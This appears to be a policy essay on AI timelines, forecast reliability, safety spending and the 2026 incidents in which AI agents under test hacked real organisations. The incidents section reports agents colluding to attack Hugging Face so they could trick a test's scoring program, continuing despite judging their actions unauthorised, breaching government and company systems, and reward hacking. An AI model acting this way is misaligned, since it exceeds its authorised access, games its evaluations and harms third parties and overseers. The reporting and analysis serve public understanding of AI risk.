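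The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from Anthropic. METR thought the company's true speed-up could be as low as 1.3. In that case, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2, which is what the project assumes for May, and there would be little reason to bring the date forward. Even in the most aggressive version of the full model, a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the simulations that match is a reasonable first response to the surprise, but some of them may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

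Other people close to the companies expect something similar a little later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Cunningham and colleagues note that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

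For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Company researchers see newer models and work where AI helps most, but they may mistake progress at their own companies for progress everywhere.

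### How earlier forecasts fared

Predicted dates for thinking machines have often been too early. In the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too cautious than too bold. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. METR measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from benchmark results, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

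Mathematics provides a more striking example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter gave 30% or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after little more than a year. A single surprise can't show that the 60% forecast was wrong, but it is consistent with the other errors.

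Forecasters who expect faster progress have predicted benchmark scores more accurately. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey the project ran, whose median date for human-level AI was 2030, were about right on benchmark scores for 2025. They underestimated how much money AI companies would earn and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their success with benchmarks is some reason to take early dates seriously. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone can predict test scores well without knowing whether the machines that achieve them will be dangerous.

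Dates further ahead have been unstable. AI Impacts' median for "every task" went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. A forecaster who keeps moving a date in the same direction should probably move it further at once, since a good forecast already accounts for the news the forecaster expects. Revisions can also go the other way. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025. By October it had moved to June 2033, according to the page of a related question by Anthony (2020), and a copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 in March 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. A government that revised its budget with every such forecast would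 keep hiring and dismissing safety researchers.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The wording of a question can mislead even the people who wrote it. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. It reported the answers as the probability of each outcome, then corrected its report after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show. The two percentages can differ widely. If every panelist was 70% sure that progress would be slow, and it then clearly was slow, nearly all of them would choose "slow", so 70% would be a bad prediction of the vote.

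Who is surveyed matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as AI Impacts to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who published at six leading conferences and journals, but its sample probably includes too few people from the top AI companies, which now publish less.

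Only 10% of those invited replied to its latest survey, and worried people may have been keener to answer. About 760 published AI researchers, 51% of those who answered, put the danger at 10% or more. On the extreme assumption that nobody who ignored the invitation would have done the same, the share falls to 4% of everyone invited. The truth is probably much closer to 51%, because most groups the organisers could compare in the 2023 survey responded at similar rates. However, they couldn't compare response rates by how worried people were, which matters most. Grace argues in *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the survey look less robust than it is.

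Neither researchers nor superforecasters have much incentive to be accurate. A researcher loses nothing by answering a survey carelessly, and no superforecaster will lose a prize for being wrong about 2100. A record of accurate short-term predictions is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.1%, both spread evenly over the years, then ten years without a catastrophe would barely separate them. An observer who had trusted them equally should still put less than 51% on the lower forecast being the right one.

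This makes it hard to offer scientific claims about extinction that people can prove or disprove, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls for in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Although nobody can test a probability of extinction, some of the steps leading to it are testable. In the same report, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that an attempt to assemble a deadly virus would probably fail because everything has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Laboratory trials can check much of that, and their results would deserve more weight than another survey.

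Asking AI models does not help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of researchers' answers. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

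A low forecast of the danger can also depend on the same precautions that people use it to argue against. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If a government did nothing because of their optimism, the forecast would be wrong. The experts on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so at least some of them expect governments to act.

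### Dividing the estimates by two or by a hundred

A sceptic might halve the researchers' 10% because worried people are more likely to answer surveys. That would cut the justified spending from $1.7 trillion a year to $850 billion, using the earlier assumptions of an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of extinction spread over 20 years. $850 billion is still not far below the American military budget. A sceptic who finds that absurd needs a different objection, such as that the money would achieve much less than an elasticity of 0.1 implies.

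If a sceptic divides the researchers' 10% estimate by a hundred, the risk is 0.1% and the spending it implies is about $17 billion a year. That is too little for a war footing, but still roughly a hundred times what Lee says goes to alignment. By the reasoning in Lee's letter, the sceptic must also think there is less than a 1% chance that the researchers' 10% is right. The sceptic would have to reject the superforecasters' estimate too, because dividing the panel experts' 5% by a hundred gives 0.05%, about a fiftieth of the superforecasters' answer to the same question.

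The sceptic cannot apply the same discount to smaller disasters either. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Dividing those figures by a hundred would leave less than a 1% chance of such an event in 24 years, which is very hard to believe of a technology that people are connecting to power grids, hospitals and weapons.

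Sceptics are more consistent if they accept forecasts of smaller disasters and doubt only those of the largest. Some of the panel's forecasters did this, expecting early accidents to frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But a sceptic who relies on such warnings has to pay for people who can investigate an accident quickly and for an emergency plan prepared in advance.

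## Safety incidents in 2026 and the dispute over urgency

In 2026, AI systems under test broke into the computers of real organisations. The damage was small, but people disagree about whether the break-ins were the early warning that some forecasters are counting on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, without some of the safeguards in the versions customers use, to see the most they could do. The tasks were very hard, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately began helping one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The reason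 they most often gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had told the police, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

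The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected to the tests, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

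OpenAI could have reacted earlier. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June a security alert pointed to related activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and begun monitoring the written reasoning of its strongest models during tests and training. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August.

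### Medicare and the breaches at other companies

The victim in Australia took longer to find out. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and that no patient records were involved, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. In September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare to tell it about the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

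OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, including some that was not public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

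Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, after hearing about OpenAI's. It suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by 24 July it had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations, the earliest in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The models had mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July, and two of them had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The company also paused some training and tightened its security. Axios reports that Meta has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing.

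### A warning or an ordinary accident

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. OpenAI also found that its models had cheated more and more during one training run, which had sometimes rewarded them for it. People who think the incidents call for urgency worry most about how late anyone noticed, because a more capable system could do far more harm in eight weeks.

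Others see a badly run test. Recorded Future, a security company, points out that the agents used familiar hacking techniques and that most of the roughly 17,600 actions investigators recovered led nowhere. It blames OpenAI for weak supervision but doesn't think the event was a harmless laboratory accident. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, also attributes the agents' behaviour to inadequate scoring and monitoring, and sees no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

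The absence of malice is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bensinger's argument for danger requires only that systems gather resources to reach a hard goal. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group, a small example of what he predicted. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The attack is therefore good evidence that capable systems can overstep their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they would try to seize power.

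The strongest support for the calmer reading is that ordinary precautions might have been enough. OpenAI estimates that the set-up it uses for customers can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this kind of test. It also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI tested this monitoring on an attack it already understood, and the next one may look different. METR and Redwood did not check how well the safeguards work, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

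If cheap precautions would have prevented the attack, the first money spent on safety should reduce this risk a great deal. This supports spending on safety but not spending by the state, since OpenAI could easily have paid for the precautions itself and a government could require them. Public money matters more for defending possible victims. According to Platformer, Hugging Face could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself during the attack and had to use Chinese ones. Nvidia has since started an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools.

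### How often, and how much worse

Anthropic is the only company that has given enough data to calculate a breach rate. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to a breach, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce around 43.

But an average like this can be badly misleading, because it treats each run as independent. At OpenAI, more than half of about 1,200 agents joined a single attack because they could influence one another. A company could complete a million runs without trouble and then have hundreds go wrong in a week. Anthropic's rate also comes from hacking tests, but the Medicare breach shows that agents can break into systems while doing quite different work.

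A rising number of reports doesn't prove that agents are behaving worse, either, because more searching will probably find more cases. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of records when Kwon testified. On the other hand, the known cases leave out any that neither the company nor the victim has noticed. OpenAI's search costs over $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. At that rate, a year of searching would cost about $180 million, which is within Lee's range for all spending on AI alignment.

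Incident reports provide even less evidence about whether worse events will follow. METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other things, whether an agent would have done something more severe in different circumstances, according to The Decoder. That would take weeks or months and require deep access to the company's systems. Until somebody does it, people will interpret the same incident according to what they already believed. Suppose two people both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% before July. One thinks such an attack is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, so she should raise her estimate to about 3%. The other thinks careless testing would have caused the attack in either case, so he should keep his estimate at 1%. Under proportional funding, she should now support about three times as much spending as before, and he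 should support the same amount.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to develop AI more slowly. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump responded two days later by calling the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

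Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to measures such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor might well have noticed what OpenAI's staff missed in May, but the accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to make a company act on an auditor's warning.

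Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned about superintelligence on 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof was announced. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. He argued that models are already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he also said AI research demands much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis.

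Experimentation is a large exception, though, because it is one of the main bottlenecks in research. Wang's comparison also leaves out the judgement that AI research requires, and AI has shown little sign of that judgement in controlled tests. His post adds little new evidence about when AI will surpass scientists, but it shows that the head of AI at a company with a strong incentive to sound confident doubts that people could control a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

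### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Andrew Ng's complaint that frightening claims are good publicity gained force after July. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that talk of machines with a will of their own benefits OpenAI by making its models look unstoppable and drawing attention away from people who "just didn't do the basics". Tech Policy Press quotes The Verge as saying that OpenAI's account "oddly reads like an advertisement" for its technology.

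Khlaaf is probably right about the basics, since OpenAI itself says safeguards it already had would have helped. But OpenAI didn't invent the attack. Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI admitted anything, and METR and Redwood, which took no payment, examined about 1,300 transcripts. The publicity has also brought OpenAI legal scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to keep its documents.

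Trump's question is a fair reply to Ng, because a company that cares only about profit has little reason to ask for rules that might ruin it. It might still welcome mild ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would accept a duty to report breaches, which would be a small burden. Support for a measure is more informative when the measure would seriously hurt the supporter's interests. According to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, even though it would end much of their employers' work.

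Wang's warning is weaker by this standard. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Wang replied to critics in general that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that its head, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted companies to use most of their computing power for customers instead of self-improvement. The delay probably hurt Meta, but serving customers is how the company makes money.

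### Do they distract from present harms?

Another objection is that fear of future machines distracts from how people already use AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger is "the technofascists" who control the software. Governments and companies can already use AI to conduct mass surveillance, manipulate people and monitor workers. Brookings would also put more urgent harms first.

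Concern about catastrophe has not pushed everything else off the agenda in Washington, though the worry that it could is reasonable because politicians have limited time. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists proposals on jobs, civil rights and data centres' energy use alongside those on dangerous models. Which bills get hearings and pass would be a better test, because introducing a bill takes little effort.

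Some remedies serve both causes. An outside auditor with access to a company's systems could look for discrimination as well as for agents that break into other people's computers. The causes conflict more over emergency powers, because someone who fears an authoritarian government has good reason to oppose putting all advanced AI under its control, even to prevent a catastrophe. This objection applies to a war footing, but much less to research grants or better security for hospitals.

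### Congress after the election

The November election gave opponents of Trump's policy far more power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If they all vote together, they need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a presidential veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants strong rules, thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the rules a lot.

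Most voters want some control over AI. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five want to keep safety rules even if they slow development, including almost 80% of Republicans. An exit poll found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, but the question combined the two subjects. Voters also approved about 33 local measures to restrict data centres, which Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The polls show support for rules but don't measure how much tax people would pay for safety research.

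Members of Congress have proposed very different measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a way to shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the strongest models to report incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the related bills approved in committee had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

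A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies could not train models using 10²⁵ or more calculations until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. In December Sanders also said that the country should treat AI development as a national emergency, which would bring some of the urgency of a war footing without wartime spending.

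Some of these ideas are less vulnerable to a veto than others. Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement, and Wiblin wants it to ask companies which models they are training and what safety results they have not published. Funding may also pass more easily than strict rules. Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISSI, the federal body he expects to regulate AI, into a budget or defence bill that Trump could not easily reject.

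### Must a disaster come first?

Wiblin guesses Congress won't override a veto until there is an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He thinks the attack did more than almost anything else to build support for acting. Many people go further and say governments act only after a disaster.

Governments sometimes act without a disaster. The United States has paid for asteroid defence although no asteroid has destroyed a city. Australia acted after a breach even though OpenAI found no access to patient records. The Australian government has accepted all the recommendations of a quick review, including a regulator that can punish companies and a duty to report incidents immediately. It plans to put them into law in 2027. A disaster also doesn't guarantee enough action. After Covid, Shulman and Thornley still had to argue for basic defences against disease.

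An earlier computer accident shows how slowly emergency response can develop, even when officials act quickly at first. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was meant to measure the internet but disabled about a tenth of the machines on it. Officials announced a national emergency response team five weeks later, but it began with four part-time workers, and building trust between similar teams around the world took until about 2005. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the case to argue that such accidents are inevitable in complex systems and useful if people learn from them. The Foundation opposes bans on whole kinds of experiment, but it too wants AI response teams built now because it doubts that they can take nearly two decades to develop this time.

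Even someone who takes the calmer view of what happened in July has a reason to spend early. Wiblin adds that after a worse incident, angry legislators who know little about AI may pass whatever bill is ready, so he wants people to draft good laws beforehand. Some members of the House have begun preparing with a group that will investigate AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. Such preparation costs far less than the programme a frightened government might adopt in a hurry.

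### Slowing down or paying more

Many who call for urgency now want time more than money. Wiblin wants companies to slow down while their models are around human level, so that the companies can test the models and check their work. Phil Aroneanu, whose campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt work on the strongest models, says a pause would also give Congress time to write good laws.

Time and money can replace each other up to a point. Suppose making advanced AI safe requires 30,000 person-years of research, which would take the 5,000 people working on it six years. If dangerous AI is four years away, a two-year delay would let them finish in time, and so would hiring another 2,500 people at the start. But if each experiment depends on the one before, extra people may not help and only a delay will. A delay achieves very little if nobody is doing the work.

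OpenAI moved staff to safety work while its training was paused in the summer. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would also link a pause to staffing, because it would last until a new department was fully staffed. Congress could therefore prolong the pause for years by not funding the staff.

Slowing down has drawbacks that safety budgets don't count, including delayed medicines and lost growth. If only one company or country slows down, its rivals may catch up, and the world gains little time. This is why Fithian wants a deal with China, and why critics of the bill fear it would weaken the United States. A pause in training would also not protect anyone from existing models, so the organisations that failed to notice Claude in their systems would still need better defences.

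## Wartime-scale programmes and present budgets

People who want a far larger effort on AI, whether for safety or for speed, often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme. Both cost far less than a major war. The United States spent about 37% of its GDP on defence in 1944. In its most expensive year, each programme took 0.4%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The table adds Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines.

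| Programme | Years | Total cost | Peak share of GDP | Goal | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.4% | An atomic bomb | The government |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.4% | A Moon landing | The government |
| Federal energy research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.1% | Clean, cheap and reliable energy | Private companies |
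| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–21 | About $18 billion by late 2020 | About 0.09% | A Covid vaccine | The government |

American GDP is now about $31 trillion, so 0.4% of it, the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, is $124 billion a year. The minimum Jones gave Gilson for AI safety, 1% of GDP, is two and a half times that share. One year at 1% would cost more than both programmes did in total, after adjusting for inflation. Someone who asks for "a Manhattan Project" is asking for much less money than Jones's minimum, and for about a hundredth of the share of GDP that the Second World War took.

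The first estimate for the atomic bomb project was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the final cost was $2.2 billion in the money of the time, about 15 times as much. President Roosevelt committed to the project in stages, giving tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval in December, the month in which physicists in Chicago first sustained a nuclear chain reaction. A government unsure how well safety spending works could also commit in stages. It should be more hesitant to copy the project's oversight, because in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about.

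### What made them work

The Congressional Research Service wrote its comparison because politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It included the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. That research cost more in total than the bomb or the Moon landing, but most people consider it less successful. This is partly because success was easy to recognise for the bomb and the Moon landing, while energy research had to make energy cleaner, cheaper and more secure at once, and these aims sometimes conflict. The government was also the only customer for bombs and Moon rockets, whereas energy technology had to sell to other buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed large projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986, after the price of oil had fallen.

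All three successes also had a scientific basis before the large budgets arrived. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938. Rockets had put people into orbit before Congress had paid for much of Apollo. Vaccine researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target. Where doubt remained, the programmes paid for several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project made both uranium and plutonium for its bombs because nobody was sure which it could produce in time, and Warp Speed backed six vaccines of three different kinds.

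AI safety research looks more like energy research. It has no agreed test of success, and researchers disagree about which approach would work. Its users would be private companies, which may ignore a safety method that makes their models slower or more expensive. Some energy experts thought regulation or financial incentives did more than new inventions to change what companies used, and the same could easily be true of AI.

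Defences against disease and cyberattack fit the pattern of successful programmes much better. Trials can show whether a vaccine works, governments can buy protective masks by the million, and engineers already know how to do much of the work.

The famous programmes were also expensive mainly because they had to build things. Roughly four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium, and only a few percent on the laboratory at Los Alamos where physicists designed the bomb. The Saturn V rockets took a third of Apollo's budget. Safety research has no comparable expense yet. It might have one if automated researchers become good enough to be worth running by the million, since somebody would have to pay for their computing power. Until then, a safety budget of $124 billion a year would have to go mostly on things like vaccine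 factories, air filters and secure software, because research could not use that much.

Funding rose fast and then fell fast in all three programmes that the Congressional Research Service compared. The cuts did little harm after the Moon landing, but the danger from AI has no obvious end date. A programme that trained thousands of people in five years and then dismissed them might lose their expertise just as AI systems became dangerous.

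### Manhattan Projects for stronger AI

Most proposals that use the name are for building AI faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version in "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would take charge of the race to superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle such a weapon. AI companies might work for the state under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with the most important researchers moving to a secure site. He wanted to beat China and stop spies from stealing the models. He also thought a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down when the work became dangerous and make its AI safe.

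Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The commission suggested giving AI and data-centre companies long-term government contracts and the highest priority for their supplies under defence law. It named no budget. It mainly wanted the government to direct industry, which is one of the three parts of a war footing.

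The commission had some reason to leave money out, because private investors already supply a great deal. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that investment in AI infrastructure and models will reach $769 billion in 2026, up from $145 billion in 2025. McKinsey doubled the figure for the first six months, so the estimate will be too high if investment falls in the second half. On that estimate, a state programme with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would add only about 16% to private investment. Buying the companies would cost far more. Buying Anthropic alone, at its valuation of $1.5 trillion when it joined the stock market, would use up 12 years of such a budget.

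The American government has so far spent much less. In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, meant to promote American dominance in AI through government science, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission had no budget until July 2026, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised $5 billion. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal funding for research is due to fall in 2027. If the government spent the $5 billion in one year, it would be 0.016% of GDP, a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

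Genesis also differs in kind from the project the commission wanted. It pays for research awards, scientific data and facilities, so most of the money will help scientists use AI, and little will go to improving the strongest AI systems. Demand for the funding was high, and the agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

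### Sabotage and a race without a winner

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a crash programme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now the Meta executive who warned about superintelligence in November. They argue that a country close to building a superintelligence would threaten every rival's survival, whether it kept control of the machine or lost it. Its rivals would spy, then covertly damage training runs with cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb the data centres. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter every country from a bid for dominance.

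The threat might not deter anyone. A rival has to notice the decisive training run in time, and improvements in software are much harder to see than a new data centre. The victim may have copies of the model elsewhere. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. But the objection to the Project still holds, because Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the rival holding back, and even a badly aimed attack could be disastrous. Secrecy didn't give the original Manhattan Project a long lead either. Soviet spies at Los Alamos sent home details of the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

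Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns against superintelligence, has a simpler objection. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which everybody loses if anybody finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because nobody knows how to control AGI. He would rather countries compete over AI tools that people can control.

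Whether he is right depends on how likely the winner is to keep control. Suppose a government values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at 20, and a loss of control by either at zero, and has a 60% chance of winning the race. If the winner were certain to keep control, racing would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. Suppose also that a deal to go slowly and share the benefits is worth 60 to each side if AI stays under control, and that the chance of this is 95%. The deal's expected value is then 57, so racing is better only if the winner has more than an 84% chance of keeping control. A government that trusted its engineers that much could reasonably race. One that took the surveys of AI researchers seriously, or doubted that its rival would cheat on the deal, could reach either conclusion, so ways of checking a deal are worth paying for.

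Other critics think the nuclear comparison itself is misleading. Gibbons agrees that in both cases a single person can make a decision that endangers millions. But AI companies release their models to the public, which no government ever did with a bomb, and much of the harm comes later, when somebody uses a model to attack a power grid or design a disease. Winning a race does nothing to prevent that. She wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats.

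The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects on political grounds to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, he points out that the Manhattan Project was a state programme run by officials, soldiers and scientists, whereas AI came out of search engines and advertising, and the people in charge are business owners with enormous conflicts of interest. He adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not humanity, and that the threat to humanity arrived with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

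Tooze also cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. The Manhattan Project accounted for well under 1% of that, so using it to show how cheaply a country can win a technological race leaves out what the race cost afterwards. Some of the $5.5 trillion went to contractors who worked to keep the government alarmed so that it would keep paying, and a large safety budget could create contractors with the same motive.

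### The same name for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, borrowed the name for the opposite purpose in a 2023 Politico article, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. He wanted the heads of the leading companies to share their plans with the government in confidence, and researchers to do the riskiest work in highly secure, state-owned data centres.

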